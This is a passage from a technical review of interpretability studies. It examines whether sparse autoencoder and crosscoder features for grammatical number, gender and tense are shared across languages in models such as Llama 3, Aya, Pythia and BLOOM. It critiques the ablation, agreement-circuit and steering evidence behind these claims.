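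Two models are too few to separate these explanations, because Llama 3 and Aya come from different companies and differ in more than the balance of their training text. The method may also have made them look more alike than they are. The team trained both SAEs on The Pile, which is mostly English, and SAEs mainly learn features for patterns that are common in their training text. Neither SAE was likely to learn a feature for a pattern found only in Turkish or Hebrew. Both would then have to represent sentences in those languages largely with features learned from English, which would raise the overlap in both models. The team did check that the Llama 3 SAE reconstructs other languages fairly well, but it could do so using mostly features learned from English.

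Other evidence suggests that Llama 3 and Aya handle languages differently in at least some respects. In *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, Trinley, Nakai and colleagues found that Aya's intermediate layers activate representations of several related languages during translation, while models trained mostly on English rely on a single intermediate language. Llama 3 and Aya could therefore have a similar proportion of shared grammatical features and still differ in the intermediate representations they use to translate.

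### Removing the shared features

Overlap between lists doesn't measure how much the probes depend on the shared features, so the team removed groups of features from the activations and tested the probes again. Removing all the multilingual features lowered the average performance of the Llama 3 probes to 61%. The team then removed only the top quarter of these features, ranked by the number of languages they mattered in and the average strength of their effect, which lowered performance to 64%.

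The paper shows the scores for the intact probes and for the probes without monolingual features only as bars in a chart, without numbers. It concludes from the chart that the probes depend crucially on the most multilingual features. The size of the drop matters for judging this conclusion. If the intact probes scored 90%, for instance, removing the top quarter would lower the score by 26 points, and removing the rest as well would lower it by only 3 more.

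The paper's abstract calls the 61% result "near-chance" performance. That is fair if half of the test sentences contain the value in question, because guessing would then score 50%. But if 80% of them contained a singular word, a probe that always predicted "singular" would score 80%, well above 61%. The paper doesn't give these proportions or define "performance", which probably means the percentage of sentences classified correctly. It also reports only averages, so the ablations don't show whether number depends on shared features more than tense does, or whether the drop was as large in Turkish as in Spanish.

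#### Why the comparison favours multilingual features

A feature counts as multilingual if it is on the lists of just two languages, even two as close as Spanish and Portuguese or Russian and Ukrainian. This low threshold affects the top-quarter result less, since that result involves the features shared by the most languages, but some of those may still be shared by fairly few. If the number of features varied inversely with the square of the number of languages sharing them, the top quarter would start at features shared by about five languages, which could all be Romance.

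The multilingual and monolingual groups also differ in size. If French shares 21 of its 32 features with one other language, at most 11 can be monolingual, and probably fewer, because French may share some of those 11 with the remaining 21 languages. Removing the monolingual features therefore takes away only a few of the features that the French probe uses, while removing the multilingual ones takes away most of them. The multilingual group probably also contains the stronger features, because features with strong effects are more likely to reach the top 32 in a second language. To test whether shared features matter more because they are shared, researchers would need to remove equal numbers of multilingual and monolingual features with similar activations.

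The 3-point difference between 64% and 61% also doesn't measure how important the less widely shared three quarters of the features are. A probe that is already close to guessing can hardly get worse. Several features may also carry the same information, so removing either group would be enough to lower the probe's accuracy. Removing only the less widely shared features would show how much they contribute, but the paper doesn't report this test.

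#### When a drop in accuracy is only a shift

A probe can fail after an ablation even though the information it needs is still there. Suppose a plural probe gives plural sentences a score of 2 and other sentences a score of −2, so it classifies both correctly. Suppose also that one feature contributes 5 to every score, so it can't help distinguish the two groups. The table shows the effect of removing that feature.

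| Sentence | Score before | Score after | Classification after |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a plural | 2 | −3 | no plural |
| Without a plural | −2 | −7 | no plural |

Accuracy on a balanced test set falls from 100% to 50%, but the gap between the two scores is still 4, so a probe with a new constant would classify every sentence correctly again.

A feature like this would also rank high in the attribution if the patch value is zero, because its contribution of 5 is larger than the gap between the groups. Since it is active in every sentence, it would probably appear on the list in many languages. It could therefore both raise the overlap and make the ablation look more damaging.

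Feature 31536 activates on plural nouns, which is good evidence that not all the shared features are of this kind. How much of the drop comes from features like 31536 is still unclear. Retraining the probes after the ablation would help clarify this, as would replacing each feature's activation with its average over all sentences instead of zero. Using the average would change nothing for a feature that is equally active everywhere.

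### Reading a value and using it

Because the SAE and the probes both work on layer 16, even a flawless ablation would not show whether the model uses the shared features when it chooses a word. Brinkmann and colleagues report anecdotally, without giving a count, that some features with a strong effect on the probe did not have a similar effect on the generated text. They attribute this to the distinction between encoding a concept and using it in generation, which other researchers have observed for factual knowledge.

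The design of the probes suggests a more ordinary reason. A plural probe is scored on detecting any plural word in the sentence, but the verb has to agree only with its subject. In "The teacher near the cars", a plural feature active on "cars" correctly raises the probe's score. If the model used that feature to choose the verb, it would wrongly write "are". Some of the features that help the probe most should therefore have no effect on the verb, or the model would make many more agreement errors.

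Conversely, a feature can affect what a model writes but have little to do with what it understands. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* describes an experiment on Google's Gemma 3 in which removing a single feature specific to French suppressed the model's ability to write French but left its comprehension of French and its general reasoning intact. This feature concerns a whole language rather than a grammatical value, but the result shows that a model can process information without the feature it needs to express that information.

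The project page for *Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts Across Typologically Diverse Languages* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) states that removing the multilingual features reduces the model's own ability to predict grammatical properties, such as subject-verb agreement, to near chance. However, the ablations in the paper measured only the effect on the probes, not on the model's own predictions.

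## What removing number features does to verb agreement

Verb agreement is a more direct test than a probe of whether a model uses its number features. Experiments in English have found features at the subject noun that, when changed, strongly affect the model's choice of verb form. For other languages, most of the evidence comes from estimates of what removing a feature would do.

### Scoring the choice of verb

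The usual measure is m = log P("are") − log P("is"), from the patching example. The minimal pair in the table comes from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), but the probabilities are invented.

| Input | P("is") | P("are") | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher | 0.10 | 0.01 | −2.3 |
| The teachers | 0.01 | 0.10 | 2.3 |
| The teachers, with one plural feature removed | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

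Removing the feature takes m from 2.3 to 0, an indirect effect of −2.3. Replacing the noun with its singular would take m to −2.3, a change of −4.6, so this feature accounts for half of the difference in m between the two sentences.

Because m compares only the two verb forms, neither has to be the model's top prediction. After "The teachers", the top prediction may be "who" or "of". General damage to the model can also bring m close to zero, so an intervention that reverses the preference is more convincing than one that only weakens it.

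### Agreement circuits in a small English model

Marks and colleagues developed the method that later studies build on. They trained SAEs on the residual stream of Pythia-70M, a six-layer model, and on the output of every attention and feed-forward block. They then used integrated gradients to estimate each feature's indirect effect on m and kept the features whose effect exceeded a threshold. They call the result a sparse feature circuit.

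Their sentences were all in English and had four structures:

- simple: "The parents" (is/are)
- verb inside a relative clause: "The athlete that the managers" (likes/like)
- verb after a relative clause: "The athlete that the managers like" (does/do)
- verb after a prepositional phrase: "The secretaries near the cars" (has/have)

Fewer than 100 nodes, each a feature or an SAE's error term at a particular token, explained most of the model's preference for the correct verb, whereas explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. To measure how much a circuit explained, the team set everything outside it to its average value and checked how much of the preference remained.

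In the reverse experiment, they ablated the circuit itself. Ablating only a few nodes eliminated the model's preference for the correct verb, whereas getting the same result with neurons required ablating hundreds. They replaced each activation with its average at that position rather than with zero, so features that are equally active in every sentence could not have caused this effect.

The comparison with neurons somewhat favours the features, because each error term is an entire vector and can contain whatever the SAE missed. Circuits without the residual stream's error terms explained much less. The ablation result doesn't have this weakness, since it held even with all the error terms left in place.

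For verbs after a relative clause, a circuit of 86 nodes explained 21% of the model's preference between verb forms. Some features detect the subject's number and directly promote matching verb forms. Others detect the start of the relative clause and help move the number information to its end, where the model predicts the verb. This circuit overlapped considerably with the one for prepositional phrases, but less with those for simple sentences and for verbs inside a relative clause. So even within English, the model doesn't use the same features for all agreement.

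### From plural nouns to plural verbs

In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) traced number through the same model in more detail. They used three of the same sentence types and added a set with longer relative clauses. They trained SAEs on the updates that attention and feed-forward blocks add to the residual stream. They also trained SAEs on the embedding matrix, which gives each token its starting vector, and on the unembedding matrix, which converts the final vector into a score for each possible next token.

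#### How they score an intervention

One verb pair is a poor measure of agreement. "Is" and "are" also introduce the progressive, as in "is running", so a feature that affects them may relate more to the progressive than to number. Solinsky and Pakhomov therefore combined 367 verb pairs in which both forms are single tokens, excluding words that are often nouns, such as "houses".

For each pair, they took the log of the singular form's probability divided by the plural's. They then weighted the pairs by how likely the model was to use each verb:

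weight = −1 / ln(P(singular) + P(plural))

A verb pair with a combined probability of 10% gets about four times the weight of a pair with 0.01%. This weighting reduces noise from rare verbs, which Pythia often gets wrong. After "The dogs that the cat sees", for example, it gives "shoots" a slightly higher probability than "shoot", though both are below 0.01%. Two penalties reduce the score when an intervention changes the total probability of a verb pair or of all other tokens, so an intervention that only stops the model from writing verbs gets a low score.

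They tested a feature by swapping its activation between the two sentences of a minimal pair. For a plural sentence that receives the singular value, the strength of the effect is

strength = (patched score − plural score) / (singular score − plural score)

A strength of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model chooses verbs as if the subject were singular. In the "teachers" example, the strength is (0 − 2.3) / (−2.3 − 2.3) = 0.5.

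To count as part of the mechanism, a feature needed both a strong effect on verb number and natural activations that differed between singular and plural sentences. For a plural feature, the threshold means roughly that a randomly chosen plural sentence has a higher activation than a randomly chosen singular one at least 85% of the time. For a singular feature, the figure is at most 15%. The second requirement excluded features such as feature 961 in the fifth layer, which reliably promoted plural verbs when its activation was raised at the end of a sentence. In unaltered sentences such as "The dogs that the woman sees", its activation followed the number of "woman", so the model could not have been using it to make the next verb agree with "dogs".

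#### The path through the model

The path starts in the embedding matrix, where Pythia has several plural features for different kinds of words. Feature 108 is strongest on words for people, such as "women" and "farmers", feature 1173 on words for objects, such as "lamps" and "buckets", and feature 365 on words related to art, learning and religion, such as "poems" and "saints". The first feed-forward block then adds more general plural features at the noun, including feature 134.

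Attention copies this information to the end of the sentence by two routes. One goes directly from the subject to the last token, where feature 966 promotes plural verbs. The other passes through the token right after the subject, such as "that" in "The dogs that the woman sees". A singular and a plural feature compete there, and the outcome determines how strongly feature 429, which marks a plural main subject, activates later in the sentence.

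In the unembedding matrix, feature 3016 raises the probability of singular verbs and feature 2871 that of plural verbs. A plural subject affects the verb mainly by suppressing feature 3016, which is active by default. Directly promoting plural verbs has a smaller effect.

Swapping feature values tests the links in this path. In sentences with a relative clause, giving feature 134 on "dogs" the value it has on "dog" moved feature 966 at the last token 75% of the way to its singular value. This swap also strongly shifted the model towards singular verbs. The opposite swap shifted the model towards plural verbs, but by less.

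Removing a number feature can also improve agreement. In "The boys that the mother", the next verb has to agree with "mother". Feature 429 marks "boys" as plural, but attention has already spread it over the tokens of the clause. Removing it from the last token increased the model's preference for the correct singular verb. An average over many kinds of sentences could hide this improvement, because the same ablation would harm agreement with "boys" after the clause.

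Solinsky and Pakhomov could not find features that show how attention identifies the subject. They removed each of the 1,024 SAE features from one attention head's query vector, which helps determine which tokens the head copies from. Removing a feature weakened the link between noun and verb by more than half in about 11.0% of cases, but removing a random direction did so in 11.6%. Without this comparison, more than 100 features would have looked important for agreement.

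### Plural as the marked value

The researchers conclude that Pythia marks plural nouns and treats singular as the default, which linguists call a privative system. In three of the four sets of sentences, the noun features they found were active on plurals and only weakly active or inactive on singulars. Only the set with long relative clauses also produced singular noun features. Swaps that removed the plural also had stronger effects than swaps that added it.

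They then trained SAEs on the embedding matrices of two larger models, Google's Gemma-2-2b and Meta's Llama-3.1-8b. This replication covers only the noun features, not the path from them to the verb. The table shows the strongest feature in each model.

| Model and feature | Position of the verb | Plural made singular | Singular made plural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, 97 | after a relative clause | 0.64 | 0.21 |
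| | after a prepositional phrase | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| | inside a relative clause | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| Gemma-2-2b, 533 | after a relative clause | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| | after a prepositional phrase | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| | inside a relative clause | 1.10 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8b, 440 | after a relative clause | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| | after a prepositional phrase | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| | inside a relative clause | 0.88 | 0.96 |

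A single feature therefore has a large effect on the verb in all three models, but the asymmetry appears only in Pythia and Gemma. In Llama, adding the plural worked better than removing it. The claim that singular is the default in Llama depends instead on nearly all its number features being active on plurals. The one exception is feature 5548, which is more active on singular nouns and mattered only inside relative clauses.

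An SAE could produce this second kind of evidence even if the model treated singular and plural alike. Suppose singular nouns are at −1 along some direction and plural nouns at +1. SAE activations are normally zero or positive, so the SAE could absorb the −1 into its constant offset and use one feature, with activation 0 for singular nouns and 2 for plurals. This would look like a plural feature and a default singular. Training would favour this solution, especially if singular nouns are more common, because it takes fewer active features than having one for each value.

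This argument can't explain the asymmetry in the swaps, because a swap moves the vector by the same distance in either direction. In Pythia and Gemma, the later layers must respond more strongly to losing the plural than to gaining it. In Pythia, this may be because several plural features normally occur together. For verbs after a relative clause, eight features had strengths of 0.20 to 0.64 when the swap made a plural noun singular. These add up to 3.6, but removing all eight should have a strength of only about 1. Their effects must therefore overlap, as they would if the later layers needed most of the features to produce a plural verb. Removing one from a plural noun would then have a much larger effect than adding one to a singular noun. Solinsky and Pakhomov also suspect that their SAEs split some single features into several.

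Evidence of a singular default also comes from models early in training, with no SAE involved. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Pythia models at training steps 256 and 512 always preferred the singular verb, whatever the subject. Every model chose the correct verb for both sentences in less than 2% of minimal pairs. By step 2,000, the median for this measure across ten training runs of Pythia-410M was 96.9%. The early preference may only reflect the frequency of words such as "is", which a model can learn before it learns agreement.

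### Plural verbs in French, Portuguese and Italian

Pythia's plural verb feature, 2871, also raises the scores of plural verbs in other languages. Solinsky and Pakhomov listed the 100 tokens whose scores it raises most. The list includes "are", "have" and "seem", as well as French *sont* ("they are"), Portuguese *são* ("they are") and Italian *hanno* ("they have"). The list for the singular feature, 3016, has no such foreign verbs.

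This finding comes only from lists of promoted tokens, and the test sentences were all in English. The lists show that raising the feature would make *sont* more likely, but not that a plural French noun activates the feature or that removing the feature would make the model write *est* ("is") instead. Three forms of "to be" and "to have" are also too few to show that the feature covers plural verbs in general in any of these languages. The feature may partly represent the meaning of "are" and "have".

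### One dictionary for several checkpoints

*Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) studied how agreement features develop in models, including the multilingual BLOOM-1B, by comparing checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training.

Training a separate SAE on each checkpoint would give a separate dictionary each time, with no reliable way to match the features. They used a crosscoder instead, which learns one dictionary for several checkpoints. It computes a single set of activations f from the activation vectors x_c of all the checkpoints, then reconstructs each vector separately:

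f = ReLU(Σ_c W_c x_c + b)

x̂_c = V_c f + b_c

A feature therefore has one activation but a different direction at each checkpoint. If the direction has almost no length at an early checkpoint, the feature contributes almost nothing there. Length doesn't measure the feature's effect on agreement, so the team also estimated how setting the feature to zero changes log P(wrong verb) − log P(correct verb). A positive change means the feature helps the model choose the correct verb.

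They then compared a feature's importance across checkpoints with the relative indirect effect (RelIE). For two checkpoints, it is

RelIE = |IE₂| / (|IE₁| + |IE₂|)

A value near 0 means that the feature matters mainly at the earlier checkpoint, and a value near 1 means that it matters mainly at the later one. For three checkpoints, RelIE is a list of shares:

RelIE = (|IE₁|, |IE₂|, |IE₃|) / (|IE₁| + |IE₂| + |IE₃|)

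A feature with effects of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3 gets (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). Effects of 0.6, −0.3 and 0.3 give the same result, because the formula uses absolute values and so doesn't show whether a feature helps or hurts. The result also doesn't show the overall size of the effects, so the researchers examined only the ten features with the largest effects at each checkpoint and set any effect below 0.1 to zero.

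### How shared features develop in BLOOM

The BLOOM checkpoints had been trained on 550 million, 6 billion, 55 billion and 341 billion tokens. Accuracy on agreement had risen sharply by the 6-billion-token checkpoint and levelled off after 55 billion, while the model's activations kept changing. The team trained crosscoders on the middle layer, using text in ten languages, 35% of it English. This mix makes an English bias less likely than in the SAEs for Llama 3 and Aya, which Brinkmann and colleagues trained on mostly English text.

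The researchers measured agreement in English, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Arabic and Hindi. One French test sentence begins *Les clients retournent et démén-*, and the model has to choose between the plural ending *-agent* and the singular *-age*. To interpret the important features, they read the passages that activate each one most and consulted native speakers for languages they didn't speak natively.

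At 550 million tokens, many of the important features were specific to one language, including two for the French word *et* ("and"). Later checkpoints had more features that responded to the same kind of word in several languages. The table shows examples from the crosscoder for the last three checkpoints, with each feature's share of its total effect.

| What the feature responds to | Languages | 6B | 55B | 341B |
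|---|---|---|---|---|
| plural "you" | French | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| plural "you" | Arabic, English, French, Hindi | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| relative pronouns (*que*, "that", "who") | Arabic, English, French, Portuguese, Spanish | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| regular plural nouns | English | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| plural nouns | all six | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

The French feature for plural "you" matters most at 6 billion tokens, and the shared one at 55 billion. This fits the idea that shared features replace language-specific ones, but it doesn't show that the French feature developed into the shared one.

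The features for plural nouns, which are the most relevant to number, don't fit this pattern. The feature shared by all six languages has most of its effect at 6 billion tokens and almost none at 341 billion, while the English feature remains fairly important throughout. Another crosscoder, for the first two checkpoints, found a plural-noun feature shared by English, French and Spanish that mattered mainly at 550 million tokens. Shared features for plural nouns can evidently appear very early and later lose most of their influence on the verb.

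Bayazit and colleagues also counted how many of the ten most influential features for number agreement each pair of languages shared. The overlap among English, French, Spanish and Portuguese fell slightly between 6 and 55 billion tokens, then rose to its highest level at 341 billion. Arabic and Hindi shared fewer features with the others, and most of Hindi's overlap came from features for punctuation and parentheses.

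The late rise in overlap may have little to do with number. At least seven features specific to the last checkpoint appear in the lists of important features for both English and French agreement. Two of them respond to punctuation or brackets. The researchers could not interpret the other five, which may include a shared number feature.

The English-only models changed more clearly. At 1 billion tokens, Pythia-1B relied on features for particular words or endings, such as "woman" and the *-ists* in "capitalists". By 4 billion tokens, it had features for broader groups, such as plural nouns for people. It learned agreement at roughly the same time, with accuracy rising from near chance to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens. BLOOM's features could have become more general in the same way, first across words and then across languages, but the evidence for the second step is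 weaker.

#### The ablation checks

All the effects reported for BLOOM are gradient-based estimates. To check its method, the team removed features in Pythia-1B and OLMo-1B, another open model, and tested four types of English agreement. They set the ten most important features to zero one at a time and compared the change in verb preference at two checkpoints. RelIE closely matched the relative size of these changes, with average rank correlations of 0.95 in both models. A measure based only on the length of each feature's direction had lower correlations, 0.79 in Pythia and 0.84 in OLMo.

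The check supports using RelIE to identify which checkpoint a feature matters more at. It doesn't show how much agreement depends on the feature, because a correlation can be high even if every effect is small. It also didn't include BLOOM or any language other than English.

Gradient-based estimates can also miss important features. Solinsky and Pakhomov found that a gradient-based search overlooked number features in the embedding matrices of Gemma and Llama, so they tested every feature individually, 16,384 in Gemma and 32,768 in Llama. The problem is probably smaller in BLOOM, because the crosscoder uses a middle layer and integrated gradients. Marks and colleagues found that simpler estimates were least accurate in early layers and that integrated gradients improved them considerably.

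### Direct evidence outside English

Marks and colleagues, Solinsky and Pakhomov, and Bayazit and colleagues all used English sentences to test SAE and crosscoder features directly. For French, Spanish, Portuguese, Arabic and Hindi, the closest evidence is the estimates for BLOOM. These concern the model's own choice of verb, so they are more relevant to agreement than ablations measured on probes. However, nobody in these studies removed the features and observed the verb in those languages.

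Newer multilingual experiments do intervene on the model, but on components other than number features. Gidi and colleagues patched attention heads to study agreement, and Boguraev and colleagues used causal interventions on number agreement and pronoun gender. In *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) found that the attention heads most important for translation also affect whether a model writes grammatically within one language. These results make shared mechanisms for agreement more plausible, but they don't show that two languages use the same number feature, because an attention head can carry many kinds of information.

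A direct test would be to remove one feature and measure how the model's verb predictions change in at least two languages. Feature 31536 in Llama 3 would be a good candidate because it is active on plural nouns in English, German, Finnish and Indonesian. If the model uses it for agreement in both English and German, removing it from a plural subject should make *is* more likely relative to *are*, and *ist* more likely relative to *sind*.

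## Changing number, gender and tense in generated text

Brinkmann and colleagues also tested their features by steering Llama 3 while it translated between English, French, German and Turkish. Changing a single feature often changed the number, gender or tense of the translation. This is better evidence that languages share features in generation than the ablations measured on probes, because the model's own words changed. Later experiments on SAE features for tense had weaker and less specific results.

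### Setting one feature during generation

Brinkmann and colleagues chose one feature by hand for each grammatical concept. They looked through the features that had influenced the probes in at least two languages and picked those whose activations were easiest to interpret. For every token the model writes, steering then takes four steps:

1. Run the model up to layer 16 and decompose the last token's vector into SAE features, the constant offset and the error term ε.
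2. Set the chosen feature to a multiple of the highest activation it reached in 20 million tokens of multilingual web text.
3. Add everything back together, including the unchanged ε.
4. Run the remaining layers on the new vector to get the next token.

Only one activation changes, from f to f′, so the procedure amounts to adding some of that feature's direction:

x′ = x + (f′ − f)v

In the invented example from the first section, the plural feature v₁ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) has activation 2 in the vector x = (1.4, 1.9, 0.5). Suppose its highest observed activation is 4 and the researcher sets it to twice that, 8. Then x′ = x + 6v₁ = (5.0, 6.7, 0.5), which is about 3.5 times as long as x. The later layers may never have received a vector like this in training, which is one reason strong steering can produce nonsense.

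If the researcher left ε out, the result would combine the effect of changing the feature with the damage from an imperfect reconstruction, as *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) points out. This damage would also differ between languages. When Brinkmann and colleagues replaced Llama 3's activations with the SAE's reconstruction alone, the model kept about 93% of its predictive performance in English and French, 90% in German and 85% in Turkish (0% is its performance with the activations set to zero). Without ε, steering could seem to work less well in Turkish only because the SAE reconstructs Turkish less accurately.

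### Steering translations in four languages

The team built minimal pairs for each category, partly from the CausalGym templates. The table gives examples, with the expected next word after each arrow.

| Category | Language | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | French | *Le docteur* → *est* ("the doctor is") | *Les docteurs* → *sont* ("the doctors are") |
| Number | Turkish | *Hemşire sonraki adımlardan emin* → *değil* ("the nurse is not sure of the next steps") | *Hemşireler sonraki adımlardan emin* → *değiller* ("the nurses are not sure") |
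| Gender | German | *Lukas lachte, weil* → *er* ("Lukas laughed because he") | *Hannah lachte, weil* → *sie* ("Hannah laughed because she") |
| Tense | French | *Louis marche parce qu'il* → *est* ("Louis is walking because he is") | *Louis marchait parce qu'il* → *était* ("Louis was walking because he was") |

After seeing two example translations in the prompt, Llama 3 translated each sentence twice, once normally and once with steering. The team then gave both translations to the unaltered model and classified them with the probes from the overlap study. They counted steering as successful when the two translations received different labels, such as "present" and "past", and ran 64 examples in each setting.

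Changing one feature was often enough, for instance, to produce a masculine pronoun instead of a feminine one, but for some concepts a single feature often failed. The team also measured selectivity, the share of translation pairs in which no probe for another concept changed its label, and found that concepts rarely interfered with each other. In Turkish, which has no grammatical gender, they tested only number and tense.

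The source sentence stays in the prompt, so steering has to override the number, gender or tense it expresses. The probes classify the finished translation with steering switched off, so a changed label must come from changed words, not from the added direction itself.

Brinkmann and colleagues then tried the same interventions on Flores-101, a collection of natural sentences with translations into 101 languages. Some worked, but others had no effect or led to degenerate text. Extreme activations often made the model repeat one token indefinitely. The team also had to tune the intervention strength for each concept and language, since languages that share a direction can still need different strengths. Choosing the strength that works best makes the success rate higher than it would be with a single fixed setting.

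### When a label flips and when it doesn't

The number probes may miss some cases where steering succeeded. For example, changing "The parent near the cars was" to "The parent near the cars were" might not flip the plural probe's label, because "cars" is plural in both. In the Turkish number pairs, *değil* is also acceptable after a plural subject, so a translation with *değil* would not show that steering had failed.

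The probes can also count failures as successes. For example, a translation that degenerates into "were were were" could flip a tense probe because it contains a past-tense verb. An intervention that changes nothing is perfectly selective under the team's definition, so a good score on either measure means little unless the setting also scores well on the other. Selectivity also covers only grammatical concepts, so a steered translation could have the right tense but the wrong meaning and still count as selective.

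The test sentences cover a narrow range. The gender items use pronouns for named people, so they don't test the gender of nouns like *libro* ("book"). For tense, the team's published examples for feature 10710 follow the pattern "When Mary was in the bed, she", which also appears in the test set. If the team steered this feature, it could have succeeded partly because they tested it on sentences like those that led them to choose it.

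The translation experiment shows that later layers respond to the same direction in similar ways when the model writes different languages. Brinkmann and colleagues don't report steering with random directions of the same length, which would have helped establish how specific this response is. Even perfect steering wouldn't show that the model normally relies on a feature. For example, steering Pythia's feature 961 could produce plural verbs even if the feature weren't part of the model's normal agreement mechanism.

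### Locating tense in eight languages

In *TenseLoC*, Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2025) studied tense in Llama-3.1-8B. They took clauses from treebanks in English, German, French, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish, Hindi and Thai, and used software to put each one in the past, present and future, as in "We lacked", "We lack" and "We will lack sufficient information". Probes trained on one language worked best on other languages of the same family. Most transferred poorly to Hindi and to Thai, which has no tense endings.

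The team used causal tracing to find which parts of the model matter for choosing a tense. A typical prompt contains the sentence "Lily the cat relaxed on the mat and she ate an apple", followed by the same sentence cut off before "ate". They added random noise to the starting vectors of the verbs, which made "ate" less likely as the next word. They then restored the original activations in a few neighbouring layers at a time and measured how much the probability of "ate" recovered. Across the eight languages, recovery peaked when they restored the output of attention near layer 16 of 32.

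The peak may not reflect tense alone, since attention near layer 16 could be carrying the whole word. The prompt already contains "ate", so the model can copy it, and noise on the verb hides both the verb's identity and its tense. In one of the team's examples, the noise changed the model's next word from "ate" to "is" rather than "eats".

### Amplifying tense features in English and German

The steering experiment covered only English and German. The model answered multiple-choice questions instead of writing the verb itself. One question was "Yesterday, the dog ___ at the mailman", with the options "barks", "barked" and "will bark". Random guessing would be correct about 33% of the time.

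Tumurchuluun and colleagues trained an SAE on Wikipedia text in seven languages, which included English but not German. They looked for features that helped a probe identify tense in English and whose directions resembled those of words like "did" and "will". From these, they kept the features that improved the model's answers on 30 practice questions per tense. To steer the model, they multiplied these features' activations by a factor α, whereas Brinkmann and colleagues set the activation to a fixed value. Multiplying leaves an inactive feature at zero, so this method can only strengthen something that the SAE already detects in the prompt.

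The table shows the percentage of correct answers for each tense when the team set α to 5 at both layers 15 and 16.

| Features amplified | English past | English present | English future | German past | German present | German future |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 39 | 76 | 63 | 60 | 44 |
| Past | 80 | 36 | 84 | 67 | 59 | 44 |
| Present | 72 | 50 | 81 | 53 | 72 | 38 |
| Future | 76 | 48 | 82 | 56 | 69 | 36 |

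The largest gain in English, from 39% to 50%, was for the present tense, where the unaltered model did little better than guessing. But the features are not specific to one tense. Amplifying the past features raised English accuracy on the future by 8 points and slightly lowered it on the past. The future features raised accuracy on the present almost as much as the present features did. This is less surprising because the 24 future features include all 15 selected for the past or the present.

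Tumurchuluun and colleagues conclude that the English features transfer to the German past and present but not to the future. They suggest that German word order, which puts the main verb at the end of a future clause, changes where the model carries tense information. The table supports a simpler explanation for at least part of the result. In German, the present and future features both raised accuracy on the present and lowered it on the other two tenses. This would happen if they made the model favour the present-tense option on every question. A feature with this effect can count as transferring to German even if it doesn't represent a particular tense in either language.

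#### German results in the wrong columns

Strengthening the features improved accuracy in German, while weakening them had little effect. The appendix gives 67% for the past and 72% for the present with α = 5 at both layers, compared with 63% and 60% for the unaltered model. With α at 0.1, accuracy was 62–63% for the past and 57–60% for the present. The paper's main results appear to show 67% and 72% for α = 0.1 because the German figures are in a different order from the column headings.

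Tumurchuluun and colleagues also set the features to zero. Removing a tense's features from both layers lowered the model's accuracy on that tense by at most 3 points in either language. They suggest that other features carry the same information and compensate for the loss. The questions also contain words such as "yesterday", so the model may not need these features to find the right answer.

#### What happens without the error term

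Before training their own SAE, the team tried Llama Scope, a published set of SAEs trained mainly on English text. Inserting these at layers 15 and 16 without amplifying any features reduced English accuracy to 13% for the past tense, 9% for the present and 14% for the future. These scores are far below chance, so in many cases the model had probably stopped answering with one of the three letters.

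This collapse comes from the SAE's reconstruction error, so it isn't evidence about whether languages share tense features. If the team had added the error term back, inserting the SAE with unscaled features would have left the activations unchanged. Their multilingual SAE reconstructs the activations much more accurately, and inserting it with unscaled features changed accuracy by no more than 1 point in either language.

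### Judging the effect with another language model

In *LinguaLens*, Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025) covered far more of grammar, with 99 linguistic phenomena in English and 46 in Chinese, from the past tense to politeness. For each one, they collected 50 sentences that contain it and 50 minimally edited versions that don't. They then looked for SAE features in Llama-3.1-8B that switch on when the phenomenon is present and off when it is absent.

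The team set a feature's activation to 10 to steer the model and to zero to ablate the feature. People couldn't easily see the effect of changing one feature, so the team had GPT-4o judge whether the phenomenon had become more or less prominent in the output. They repeated this with randomly chosen features from the same layer. The table gives the percentage of outputs that GPT-4o judged to have changed in the intended direction.

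| Phenomenon | Set to 10: selected features | Set to 10: random features | Set to zero: selected features | Set to zero: random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 12 | 4 | 48 | 44 |
| Linking verb | 52 | 24 | 48 | 40 |
| Politeness | 60 | 32 | 44 | 20 |

The random features provide a baseline for interpreting these results. Ablating the past-tense features gave 48%, only 4 points more than the 44% for ablating random features. Jing and colleagues suspect that the interventions lower the overall quality of the text and that this influences GPT-4o's judgement. Raising the past-tense features had a larger effect, but the difference from random features was still only 8 points, or about four outputs in 50.

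To combine the two tests, the team divides each difference by its largest possible value and takes the harmonic mean of the two results. For the past tense, steering gives (12 − 4)/(100 − 4) and ablation gives (48 − 44)/48, both about 8%. The combined score is therefore also about 8%, compared with 47% for politeness.

They also compared the features for 24 phenomena that exist in both Chinese and English. The two languages shared fewer features for word forms and sentence structure than for meaning and social use, such as politeness. This seems to conflict with the extensive sharing that Brinkmann and colleagues found, but only two of the 24 phenomena concerned word forms. Chinese also marks few words for number and has no tense endings, so the two languages have little to share in these areas. The steering results don't resolve the apparent conflict, because the team did not report using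 English features to steer Chinese text.

### Steering tense without an autoencoder

Tense itself isn't hard to steer, at least in English. Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, used labelled sentences instead of an SAE to find directions for tense and aspect in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. For the past tense, for example, they averaged the activations of past-tense sentences, giving less weight to dimensions in which those activations varied a lot. They then added a multiple of this direction to the last token's vector at every step of generation.

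The main measure, efficacy, is the share of outputs that are not degenerate and that a probe classifies as having the intended tense or aspect. An output is degenerate if it has no verb or repeats itself too much, as in "were were were". The models were tested on writing any sentence, repeating a given sentence, and rewriting a sentence in another tense or aspect.

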